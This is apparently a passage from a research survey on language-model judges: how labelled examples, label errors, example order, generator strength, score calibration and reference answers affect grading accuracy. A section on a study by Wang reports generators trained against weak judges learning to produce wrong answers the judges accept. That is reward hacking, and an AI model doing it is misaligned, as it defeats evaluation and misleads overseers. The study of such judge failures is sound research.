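Even a balanced set of examples can lead to poor accuracy if the order is bad. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) tested all 24 orders of four film reviews, two positive and two negative, on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 0.1 to 175 billion parameters. The same model could exceed 85% accuracy with some orders and be close to guessing with others. Larger models varied less on film reviews, but some still varied a lot on another task. Adding more examples raised accuracy but did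 not remove the variation.

An order of examples that works well for one model may work badly for another. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 51.6% with the 0.8-billion version. Between the GPT-3 models with 2.7 and 175 billion parameters, the correlation in how well the orders worked was only 0.05. We would therefore learn little about which order suits a small judge by testing orders on a large one.

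Most of the bad orders made a model predict one label far too often. Contextual calibration raised the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 but left large differences between orders. Lu and colleagues instead had the model write new inputs in the style of the examples, then classified these inputs with each order. They preferred orders whose predicted labels were spread most evenly, as measured by the entropy

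−Σ p_v · log p_v,

where p_v is the share of inputs that receive label v. This method and a variant that penalises overconfidence improved results by an average of 13% in relative terms. On film reviews, choosing orders by entropy raised the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 66.8% to 81.8%, but the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 only from 78.0% to 80.2%. For a judge, the method would favour orders that lead it to accept about half of the answers, which is only right if about half are correct.

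More recent models are less sensitive in some respects. In the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), larger and instruction-tuned models depended less on the most common label among four examples. *Order Matters* (2025) still found that order has a considerable effect and that it is hard to find orders that work well everywhere. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that position had little effect when models reasoned at length before answering. That paper studied the position of answer options and of information in the prompt, so its result is only a hint that the order of examples would affect a reasoning judge less.

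### How many wrong marks a model can tolerate

Some labels may be wrong, for instance when a faulty solution reaches the right final answer. In *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026), small transformers trained from scratch on simple tasks classified every new input correctly even with 40% of the labels in the prompt flipped, provided the classes were far enough apart. Those transformers were trained on exactly this kind of task, though, and language models are less robust to wrong labels.

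In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, Bodner (2026) measured how much wrong labels reduce the accuracy of models that choose from a list of options, for example to route a customer's message. For each new text, the prompt contained the most similar texts from a labelled collection. With correct labels, these examples raised the accuracy of Jev, the main model tested, by 7.7 points over a prompt without examples. When 30% of the labels were wrong, accuracy fell by 3.9 points if the wrong labels were random and by 7.0 if they were plausible alternatives. With plausible errors at that rate, the examples no longer gave a clear benefit. Six other models lost 12.6 points on average, and four of them did worse than without examples. With 10% plausible errors, Jev lost 1.8 points and still did 8.1 points better than without examples on the two datasets tested.

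Bodner also mislabelled examples in prompts that contained three correct ones, using texts that Jev got right about 92% of the time. One wrong label lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, two by 11.4 and three by 38.2. In a related test, mislabelling correct examples lowered accuracy by an average of 13.1 points more than deleting them, because a wrong label also counts as evidence for another option. Wrong labels that all named the same alternative lowered accuracy by 13.2 points more than ones that named different alternatives. A judge has only two verdicts, so every wrong label on a correct answer names the same alternative. Mistakes in a judge's examples may therefore do more harm than random mistakes among the many options in Bodner's main tests.

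*Zero-to-Strong Generalization* (Liu, Chao and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B with correct and random labels on 17 ordinary classification tasks and on two tasks with 28 and 77 classes. The effect of label correctness depended heavily on the task. The scores below are Llama-3-8B's F1, averaged over the classes and tasks.

| Tasks | Labels in the prompt | No examples | 4 examples | 8 examples | 16 examples |
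|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 ordinary tasks | random | 40.7 | 42.7 | 50.3 | 43.8 |
| 17 ordinary tasks | correct | 40.7 | 53.3 | 56.6 | 61.1 |
| 2 tasks with many classes | random | 21.4 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| 2 tasks with many classes | correct | 21.4 | 21.0 | 26.5 | 29.1 |

On the ordinary tasks, even random labels were better than no examples, and correct labels were better still. On the tasks with many classes, random labels were far worse than no examples, and adding more randomly labelled examples did more harm. A judge also has few labels, but its instruction already names them, so random labels may not help it as they did on the ordinary tasks.

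When the examples were worked maths solutions, their text mattered as well as their answers. Llama-3-8B solved 44.3% of GSM8K problems without examples and 55.0% with correct solutions in its prompt. Solutions with invalid reasoning still helped, giving 48.8%, but solutions unrelated to their questions lowered the score to 3.9%. The model was solving problems, not judging solutions, so the test doesn't show how a faulty solution marked "correct" would affect a judge.

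### Small and large models

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) found that large models followed flipped labels, while small ones mostly ignored them. *When Context Misleads* (2026) found that larger Qwen3 base models were better at learning from examples but generally worse at resisting misleading ones. Even a capable commercial model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored only 13.6% on the paper's benchmark.

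Krishna Kumar found that flipped labels on film reviews can mislead newer small models too. A single flipped example lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by only 5 to 10 points, so most of the damage came from adding more. Flipped labels did little damage on a task the model did badly without examples, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. It scored 40.6% without examples, 78.4% with eight correctly labelled ones and 71.6% with eight flipped ones, perhaps because the examples also helped in other ways, such as showing what kind of question pairs to expect.

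The harm from wrong marks therefore depends on more than the model's size. It also seems to depend on how confident the model is about the particular input. In Bodner's experiment with 30% plausible errors, accuracy fell by 15.5 points on texts where Jev, without examples, had given its preferred option a probability between 0.5 and 0.8. It fell by only 5.3 points where that probability was higher. A weak judge is probably unsure about many answers, so correct marks help it more and wrong ones harm it more.

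### Rules that contradict the judge's beliefs

Safety judges provide a test of confident beliefs. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) had 13 models decide whether users' requests were safe. The first test used 194 English requests with slang or references to events from after July 2024, which most of the judges didn't know. Explaining these terms raised the judges' F1 score by an average of 0.06, while explanations of unrelated terms made little difference. With the relevant explanations, some smaller models became competitive with GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. On a second dataset, in four other languages, the judges mostly knew the terms already, and explanations brought no consistent benefit.

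The researchers then changed the definition of "unsafe". One version counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any sexual content as unsafe. A stricter version counted any mention of a sensitive subject as unsafe, even a request for help. On the multilingual dataset, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts to follow the new definitions, but they changed only about 5%. Removing the standard definition from the prompt hardly affected accuracy, which suggests that the judges had been applying their own idea of safety.

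The judges changed more than twice as many verdicts when they sorted the same requests into classes "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe", with the same definitions but no mention of safety. They had therefore understood the new definitions, at least in part, but those words seem to have kept them to their usual standard.

These results are more relevant to answer keys with unusual rules than to ordinary marks of correctness. If a key counts a missing unit as an error, a judge that has high confidence that 33 is the right number of eggs may keep accepting "33" despite both the instruction and the examples. Most correctness marks don't redefine anything. Marking the ticket answer "incorrect" applies the ordinary meaning of the word to a wrong sum. The results don't imply that a judge will ignore such marks, because Alloula and colleagues changed written definitions and didn't use labelled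 examples, and because safety training gives models unusually firm judgments about what is unsafe.

Together, the two findings suggest that examples are better at giving a judge information than at changing its standard. For example, a labelled answer might show a judge that a formula applies only to right-angled triangles, and the judge could then use that fact on another problem. It is uncertain whether a small judge would learn this from a mark alone, because Alloula and colleagues gave explicit explanations.

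### Choosing and checking the examples

The simplest precaution is to include both correct and incorrect answers, and to avoid a large majority marked correct. However, if all the incorrect answers come from hard questions, the judge may learn to reject answers to hard questions. Sampling several answers to each question can help avoid this by providing a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. A balanced prompt still needs testing, because *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* found that spreading the correct option evenly over the letters in multiple-choice examples may worsen position bias in models with fewer than a trillion parameters.

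Ahmad and colleagues recommend testing at least four sets of examples and reporting the average and spread alongside a zero-shot result. Varying the order within each set would show how much of the spread comes from order. Good orders don't carry over between models, so each new judge needs its own test. Balanced examples don't guarantee good verdicts, as the error counts for Ahmad and colleagues' judge show.

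For a prompt with a handful of fixed examples, a person can read every solution and remove any with a doubtful label. Bodner's comparison of deleted and mislabelled examples supports removing them. Spot checks help less with a large collection from which a program picks new examples for each target. Checking a random 10% of the labels recovered only 0.7 of the 7.0 points lost to plausible errors, and checking the 10% that the program picked most often recovered 1.0. Discarding examples whose labels conflicted with the model's own judgement didn't help. For a weak judge it could be harmful, because it would remove the labels that correct the judge's mistakes.

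If the answer key has an unusual rule, it is worth testing the judge on pairs of answers that differ only in whether they break it, such as "33" and "33 eggs". Neutral verdicts such as "1" and "2", each with a definition, may make the judge follow the rule more often. They may also make the judge easier to mislead with wrong marks, so the test should include ordinary answers that the rule doesn't affect.

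## Experiments that vary the strength of the model being judged

A stronger model may not be the best source of examples for a weaker judge. A fair test would keep the questions and marks the same and change only which model wrote the example answers. Nobody appears to have published such a test with a judge. All the available evidence is indirect, coming from models that solved problems, judges that saw no examples, and judges trained on labelled answers.

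### Who should write the examples

Models that solve problems don't clearly benefit from a stronger model's examples. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026), weaker models did better with worked solutions they had written themselves than with solutions from stronger models or from the dataset, even when some of their own solutions reached a wrong answer. The paper attributes this to a model being able to follow and reuse its own way of reasoning more easily. The advantage over the dataset's solutions was smaller for Qwen3-14B than for Qwen3-8B, so using self-written solutions may matter most for small models.

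*Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found only a small gap between a model's own solutions and those of the larger Qwen3-32B. However, each solution answered the question the model then had to solve, so it worked more like a reference answer than an example.

Training experiments also suggest that weaker teachers can produce better students. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that small models tend to learn better from small teachers than from large ones. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), the strongest teacher, Kimi-K3, scored 27.0 on the test, but the model trained on its answers scored 19.7, the lowest of all the students. The best student, which had a mid-ranked teacher, scored 22.8.

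A judge has to learn from its examples what wrong answers look like, whereas a solver can copy the method in a worked solution. A judge that can't follow a long solution learns very little from the label "incorrect" at the end. A weak model's solutions are easier to follow, but they may not contain the kind of mistake that the judge will meet in the target answers, depending on which model wrote those answers.

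### A stronger model's mistakes are harder to catch

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 models as both generators and judges. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. The test covered 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 reasoning problems in ordinary language. The judges saw no labelled examples or reference answers and wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

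Strong generators make most of their mistakes on hard problems, which could distort a comparison. To avoid this, the researchers measured the true negative rate only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once, using one wrong answer per generator for each problem. They measured the true positive rate in the same way, on problems that every generator solved at least once.

Judges caught a far smaller share of the stronger generators' mistakes. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the judges showed the same pattern in all three subject areas. The true positive rate, the share of correct answers that judges accepted, was mostly above 70% and rose slightly with stronger generators.

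The earlier illustration used invented numbers and lacked this measurement. If Qwen2.5-72B accepted 95% of the correct answers from both generators, its d′ would fall from 2.1 on the other generator's answers to 0.7 on Qwen3-32B's, where even the best threshold would give a balanced accuracy of only about 0.64.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to surface errors, meaning self-contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or facts, and solutions that never reach a final answer. They had GPT-4.1-mini look for these in 98,782 wrong answers and found fewer in those from stronger generators. The tank answer contains such an error, 200 − 48 = 162. The ticket answer is closer to a strong model's mistake, because its calculations are all correct but it takes the discount off only one ticket. The explanation is plausible, but it depends on GPT-4.1-mini's judgments, and they didn't test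 whether removing surface errors from a weak model's answers would make them as hard to judge as a strong model's.

Judges accepted a larger share of correct answers on easy problems than on hard ones, but the share of wrong answers they rejected showed no clear trend with difficulty. The exceptions were Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, which reason at length and also rejected more of the wrong answers on easy problems. Judges often solve the problem themselves and compare results, so they reject a correct answer when their own solution is wrong. On hard problems, GPT-4o had made a mistake in its own solution in 39.1% of its wrongful rejections.

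These findings complicate the advice to use hard questions to get enough wrong answers from a strong model. A weak judge may be unable to solve those questions, and then it can't tell why one solution is marked correct and another incorrect. Sampling many answers to questions of medium difficulty would take longer but might give the judge examples it can understand. Zhou and colleagues found that a judge's own ability to solve problems mattered most at medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 0.65 even for the more capable judges.

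A larger judge doesn't fully solve the problem either. When judges filtered a strong generator's answers, GPT-4o improved the results little more than Qwen2.5-7B did, because both missed most of the mistakes. Filtering worked better on weaker generators. On one group of 181 mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points behind Gemma2-27B before GPT-4o filtered their answers and 2.5 points behind afterwards.

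### Mistakes in olympiad proofs

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on much harder material. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to 80 recent mathematics competition problems, and human experts marked each of the 1,860 steps. A step counted as incorrect if it contained a mistake, relied on an earlier mistake or lacked proper support. The paper reports the average and the harmonic mean of each judge's true positive and true negative rates, and these two figures determine the two rates in the table.

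| Judge | Correct steps accepted | Incorrect steps rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 86.5% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 93% | 57% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93% | 38% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 10% | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 13% | 48.8% |

The weaker judges accepted almost everything, but examples that make them stricter would improve only Llama-3.3-70B. A better threshold could raise its balanced accuracy to about 67%, if its scores follow the usual bell curves. It wouldn't help Qwen2.5-7B, which accepted incorrect steps slightly more often than correct ones.

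One of the mistakes shows why leniency is hard to correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim in a proof but showed it for only one input. Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open judge, accepted the step without mentioning the gap. The step contained no false calculation, so a judge could find the error only by checking whether the argument supported the whole claim.

The researchers also compared how often the three frontier models caught each other's mistakes and their own. All three caught mistakes most often in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest generator, which wrote 4 fully correct solutions out of 72. But a stronger generator's mistakes weren't always harder to catch. GPT-5 wrote more fully correct solutions than Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet both models caught Gemini's mistakes less often than GPT-5's.

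### Judges trained on weak or strong models' answers

If strong and weak models make different mistakes, a judge might do best with examples from a model about as strong as the one it has to assess. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training judges on examples instead of putting the examples in prompts. They divided generators into a weak group, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and a strong group, which solved 42% to 50%. They then trained some judges on the weak group's answers and others on the strong group's.

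Each judge compared two answers from the same generator, one correct and one incorrect. It had to choose the correct one in both orders for the comparison to count, so random choices would score 25%. Three measures describe the results, where Acc is this accuracy:

FutureProof = Acc(weak-trained judge, strong answers) − Acc(weak-trained judge, weak answers)

RefreshAdvantage = Acc(strong-trained judge, strong answers) − Acc(weak-trained judge, strong answers)

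BackCompatibility = Acc(strong-trained judge, weak answers) − Acc(weak-trained judge, weak answers)

The first measures how much worse a judge does when it assesses answers from newer, stronger models than the ones it learned from. The second measures how much it helps to train the judge on the stronger models' answers instead, and the third shows whether a judge trained this way can still assess older models. The table gives accuracies on new mathematics questions for judges trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which here teaches a judge to prefer correct verdicts over incorrect ones.

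| Judge | Training answers | Accuracy on weak answers | Accuracy on strong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 30.8% | 27.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | weak | 39.4% | 33.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | strong | 39.6% | 40.9% |
| Ministral-8B | none | 33.8% | 29.1% |
| Ministral-8B | weak | 56.4% | 54.9% |
| Ministral-8B | strong | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-24B | none | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| Mistral-24B | weak | 68.6% | 65.4% |
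| Mistral-24B | strong | 66.3% | 69.7% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, FutureProof was −5.5 points, RefreshAdvantage was +7.0 and BackCompatibility was +0.2. Across the three judges and three training methods, FutureProof ranged from −6.2 to −0.9, RefreshAdvantage from +0.3 to +7.6, and BackCompatibility from −3.3 to +2.1. According to the paper's text, Mistral-24B trained with DPO had the largest RefreshAdvantage, but the paper's table of scores lists that judge at 4.4 points. The 7.6 is for Ministral-8B trained with a combination of DPO and ordinary fine-tuning. This undermines the paper's claim that larger DPO-trained judges gain more from newer answers.

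FutureProof overstates how quickly a judge goes out of date. The untrained judges also did 2.7 to 4.7 points worse on the strong generators' answers, because those answers were harder to judge. RefreshAdvantage is more informative because both judges assess the same answers.

On the mathematics problems, training on strong answers raised accuracy by 4.1 points on strong targets and lowered it by 1.1 points on weak ones, averaged over the nine combinations. If strong answers were better training material for any purpose, they should have helped with weak targets too, so the match between training answers and targets mattered more here than the strength of the model that wrote the training answers. The evidence for this is weaker on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, where training on strong answers changed accuracy by +1.3 to +4.4 points on strong targets and by −0.2 to +1.4 points on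 weak ones.

This suggests taking the prompt's examples from the model being judged, or from one of similar strength. If that model is small and often makes arithmetic mistakes, a frontier model's subtle errors could be the wrong examples. If it is a frontier model, examples from a small model could teach the judge to look for mistakes that rarely occur. In that case, a stronger model is the right source because it makes the same kinds of mistakes as the model being judged, whether or not it is better at the task.

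However, the training results may not carry over to prompts. The mathematics judges were trained on 70,000 comparisons that included GPT-4o's written reasoning, and training changed their weights. A prompt contains only a few example answers, often with a mark and no reasoning. Comparing two answers also requires no acceptance threshold, so the training gains must come from a better ability to tell good answers from bad ones, which examples in a prompt have rarely improved.

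Researchers could use prompting to test, with little compute, whether examples work best when they come from the same generator as the answers being judged. They could have a weak and a strong generator answer the same questions, and keep the questions on which each generator produced both correct and incorrect answers. They could then build one prompt from each generator's answers, with the same questions and correctness labels in the same order. A small judge would use each prompt to assess new answers from both generators. If matching matters, each prompt should work best on answers from the generator that wrote its examples. If example quality matters more, the strong generator's examples should work best on answers from both.

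### When the generator learns what the judge accepts

In the experiments so far, the generators had no information about how the judge would assess them. Developers also train generators by rewarding answers that a judge accepts. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, studied what happens when that judge makes mistakes. Wang trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K problems. The reward depended on how strongly a judge favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked if the final answer was correct. The judges stayed fixed and had no reference answers or labelled examples.

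The generators learned to produce answers that the judges accepted, but they did not get better at mathematics. The table shows the results for the smaller generator, which solved 33% of a separate set of problems at the start. Wang set each judge's threshold so that the judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers.

| Judge | AUROC at the start | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Generator's accuracy at step 150 |
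|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 21% |

Judges that discriminated better at the start were harder to fool. Across 12 pairs of judge and generator, a judge's initial AUROC correlated at −0.69 with how badly the generator eventually fooled it. Within each model family, the larger judge was also harder to fool, but judges of similar size from different families varied widely, as the last three rows show.

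As a control, Wang trained the generators with the true answers as the reward. This raised the larger generator's accuracy by 5.4 points, so its failure to improve when the judges supplied the reward came from the judges' mistakes. The smaller generator gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its failure to improve under the better judges may have had other causes.

The answers that fooled the judges looked like ordinary solutions. In one problem, three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The larger generator found all three numbers correctly but added them to get 31 instead of 41, and Qwen2.5-7B accepted the answer. Training reinforces any answer the judge accepts, so such errors can arise without deliberate deception.

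The same process could make a fixed set of examples less useful as training proceeds. Suppose a developer collects the generator's wrong answers before training and puts them in the judge's prompt. If these examples help the judge catch those mistakes, the generator loses reward for them and makes them less often. The remaining wrong answers are increasingly ones the judge accepts, and the old examples don't include them. This is an inference, since Wang didn't test judges with examples, but the experiment does show that a fixed threshold becomes outdated. The threshold that let through 16% of wrong answers for Qwen2.5-7B let through 47% later.

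The obvious remedy is to collect and mark new answers as training proceeds. In a prompt, new examples can replace the old ones without retraining the judge. Singh and colleagues' results suggest that replacing the old examples may be better than adding to them. When the researchers took judges trained on weak answers and trained them further on strong ones, accuracy on strong answers rose to 37.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and 66.1% for Mistral-24B, but stayed at 54.8% for Ministral-8B. All three scores were 3.7 to 4.3 points lower than those of judges trained only on strong answers, although the researchers say this gap largely disappeared for two of them.

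New examples should also come from training against the judge that will read them, because a collection of one judge's mistakes may leave out many of another's. Wang tested Llama-3.2-3B as a judge on wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges. The answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge fooled Llama little more often than ordinary wrong answers did, while those that had fooled the two larger Qwen judges were partly effective against Llama.

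It is less clear how much a stronger generator adds to the danger. One theory is that the more capable the generator is relative to the judge, the sooner the judge fails. In two comparisons that Wang planned in advance, the judge with the larger lead over its generator was fooled sooner, which contradicts the theory, but 12 pairs were too few to be conclusive. Only one judge was smaller than its generator, and it solved the problems about as well as the generator did, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the judge is clearly weaker.

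### Mistakes that the judge shares

Examples are supposed to reveal flaws that the judge would otherwise miss, which is hardest when the judge would have made the same mistake itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice exams. Among 71 models, two models that were both wrong agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

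Shared mistakes matter most when a judge checks an answer against its own solution. Kim and colleagues studied a simple version of this, using the judge's own answers as the answer key. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, since it gave them credit for mistakes it shared, and underrated more accurate ones. A model that got every question right would score no higher than the judge's own accuracy.

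A weak judge may share relatively few mistakes with a strong model. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses and measured the correlation between their errors. The correlation averaged 0.42 between frontier models from different companies, but only 0.07 between a frontier model and a small open one. The study compared judges only with each other, so a judge's errors might still coincide with those of the model that generated the responses. The small judges were also right only 66% of the time on average. A judge that often errs at random would have a low error correlation with any other model, but it wouldn't be good at catching that model's mistakes.

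Two other papers tested more directly how models judge answers from themselves or related models. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written them. They accepted their own mistakes more readily than other models' mistakes, even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each generator's errors were. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that strong problem solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own model family. Checking answers from another family brought the largest gains.

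Qwen2.5-72B may therefore have missed so many of Qwen3-32B's mistakes partly because the two models are related. Zhou and colleagues found the decline in nearly all the judges, so family relationships can't be the only cause, but this pair probably overstates the effect of strength.

A small judge from a different model family than the generator is the safer choice, because good examples may not correct an error that both models make. If the judge also applies a group discount to only one ticket, it won't detect the error in the ticket answer. The label "incorrect" doesn't identify the wrong step, so the judge could attribute the error to the multiplication or the layout instead. A second answer to the same question, with the discount applied to all three tickets and labelled "correct", would make the error much easier to find.

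## Experiments with other uses of the same labels or the same stronger model

A developer with a stronger model and an answer key can use the labels to correct the judge's scores afterwards, instead of putting labelled examples in the judge's prompt. The developer can also have the stronger model answer the target question or criticise the target answer. Most studies of these alternatives didn't also test labelled examples, so they give only indirect evidence about whether examples are worth using.

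### Correcting the scores afterwards

To correct a judge's scores, a developer has it score the labelled answers without seeing the marks, then uses the marks to work out what its scores mean. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, do this with quantile matching, an older statistical method that replaces each of the judge's scores with the human score of the same rank:

g(s) = F_H⁻¹(F_J(s))

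Here F_J(s) is the share of labelled answers that the judge scored s or lower, and F_H is the same share for the human scores. If 20% of the judge's scores are 3 or lower, a judge's 3 becomes the human score at the 20th percentile.

When the labels are only "correct" and "incorrect", the formula amounts to choosing a new acceptance threshold. Suppose a judge scores 100 labelled answers from 1 to 5 and accepts those scoring 4 or 5.

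| Judge's score | Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Share with this score or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35 | 15 | 100% |
| 4 | 12 | 18 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 10% |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 5% |

Half of the answers are incorrect, so the lower half of the judge's scores should count as "incorrect". Scores from 1 to 4 make up half of the total, so only a 5 now counts as "correct". The true positive rate falls from 94% to 70%, the true negative rate rises from 34% to 70%, and balanced accuracy rises from 64% to 70%. The judge still accepts 15 incorrect answers, and no threshold can separate them from the 35 correct ones that also got a 5.

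Real scores show the same limit. Subasic and colleagues had four judges rate responses from five datasets on a five-point scale. Of 17 correction methods, 14 brought the ratings significantly closer to human ones, but the median rank correlation with the human ratings stayed at 0.49. Correction also narrowed the gap in error between the two smaller judges and the two larger ones. This makes small judges more attractive for estimating average quality, but it doesn't mean they can tell which answers are better as well as the larger judges can.

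For judges that report probabilities, Li uses a logistic correction:

logit(p′) = a · logit(p) + b

The logit of p is the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), and the labelled answers determine a and b. If a = 0.5 and b = −0.4, a stated 90% becomes 67%, and the judge must state more than 69% for the corrected probability to exceed 50%. A negative a would reverse the judge's ranking, so even a judge that is usually wrong can be useful. Li proves that in a panel whose members make independent errors, a judge that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time. In practice, judges often make the same mistakes, and many weak judges are too close to 50% for reversing them to help.

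Setting a threshold this way takes more labels than a short prompt contains. If half of all answers are correct, an estimate of that share has a standard error of 18 percentage points with eight labelled answers and 5 points with 100. But the extra labels don't make the prompt longer. The closest thing to a direct comparison is Zhan and colleagues' medical experiment, in which a fitted threshold was more accurate than examples in the prompt.

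*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it assesses, no correction method can cut the number of true labels needed to evaluate the model by more than half. An evaluation that would need 1,000 labelled answers without a judge would still need at least 500 with one, however many verdicts the judge gave. The limit applies to estimates of a model's overall performance, not to the accuracy of single verdicts.

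### Reweighting the judge's observations

A new threshold leaves the judge's ranking of answers as it was. Labels can change the ranking if the judge reports several separate observations about each answer. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, had 21 judges compare pairs of responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and level of detail. The 50,013 pairs came from 17 datasets. A formula then combined each judge's comparisons into a choice between responses A and B:

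P(A is better) = σ(b + w · d)

In this formula, d lists the judge's comparisons, w gives each attribute a weight, b is a constant, and σ turns the weighted sum plus b into a probability. Suppose a judge finds A more correct (+1) and B more detailed (−1), and b is 0. With weights of 0.5 for correctness and 1 for detail, the total is −0.5 and B wins. If the labels show that correctness matters more, the weights might become 1.5 and 0.2. The total is then +1.3 and A wins, although the judge's comparisons are the same.

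With weights learned from labels, average accuracy on new pairs rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. The average gain fell to 4.0 points without one dataset, whose labels were easy to predict because of differences in style. Cao and colleagues also compared reweighting with fine-tuning for four of the judges, using different numbers of labels per dataset.

| Judge | Original judge | Reweighted, 32 labels | Reweighted, 256 labels | Fine-tuned, 256 labels | Reweighted, all labels | Fine-tuned, all labels |
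|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 66.0% | 67.8% | 65.7% | 69.5% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 67.2% | 70.8% | 66.4% | 71.6% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 71.0% | 74.3% | 75.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9% | 66.7% | 70.2% | 64.8% | 72.0% | 68.5% |

Using 32 labels helped the smallest of these judges, but not the two largest. In a separate test of nine judges on three datasets, the gains levelled off after 128 to 256 labels. Reweighting was better than fine-tuning for all four judges with 256 labels, but fine-tuning was better for three of them with all the labels, about 2,000 per dataset. Cao and colleagues didn't test putting 32 labelled examples in a prompt, although a prompt could hold that many.

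One experiment used a prompt that named the six most influential attributes as criteria. Qwen3.5-4B reached 66.8% with this prompt and 68.6% when the formula reweighted the same six attributes. The prompt left the judge to decide how much each criterion should count. Labelled examples leave it to infer even more.

Reweighting needs many calls to the judge. Comparing two responses on 87 attributes in both orders takes 174 calls, and the version with six attributes takes 12. Reweighting also can't correct a wrong observation by the judge. When two judges preferred different responses, they still agreed on about 84% of attribute comparisons, but on only 66% of those about final-answer correctness. Most of the datasets record preferences, so the results are weaker evidence about a judge that has to detect a wrong sum.

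### Giving the judge the stronger model's answer

A stronger model's own answer gives the judge something to compare the target with, as a graded answer to the same question does. If the stronger model calculates that three students pay $90, a judge that overlooked the missing discounts can still detect that the target's $110 doesn't match.

A small judge given the correct answer can do better than a much larger judge without it. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on 4,530 answers to questions about solar-cell research. With reference answers, Qwen3-8B wrongly accepted 17.0% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejected 7.3% of correct ones, and its agreement with the truth, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.62. Without reference answers, Claude Opus had a kappa of 0.56 and wrongly rejected 30.7% of correct answers. The test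 favours judges with reference answers, because Claude Opus could not verify statistics about a collection of papers by itself. The reference answers came from an answer key, not from a stronger model.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, used GPT-4o to write the references. Eleven open models then judged which of two responses was better on five datasets, and accuracy was how often they made the same choice as humans. The RefEval prompt includes a reference, and the researchers also wrote a similar prompt without one. The table gives the overall averages and the results for six of the judges.

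| Judge | Basic prompt | Improved prompt, no reference | RefEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 47.0% | 61.2% | 69.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.1% | 72.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.0% | 71.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 73.5% | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 79.4% | 83.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.2% | 85.6% | 85.9% |
| Average of all 11 | 72.3% | 73.7% | 79.1% |

The paper's headline gain of 6.8 points compares RefEval with the basic prompt, so part of it comes from better instructions. The average gain over the improved prompt is 5.4 points. Scores for individual judges show that the seven with up to 12 billion parameters gained 5.8 points on average, while the four larger ones gained 1.4.

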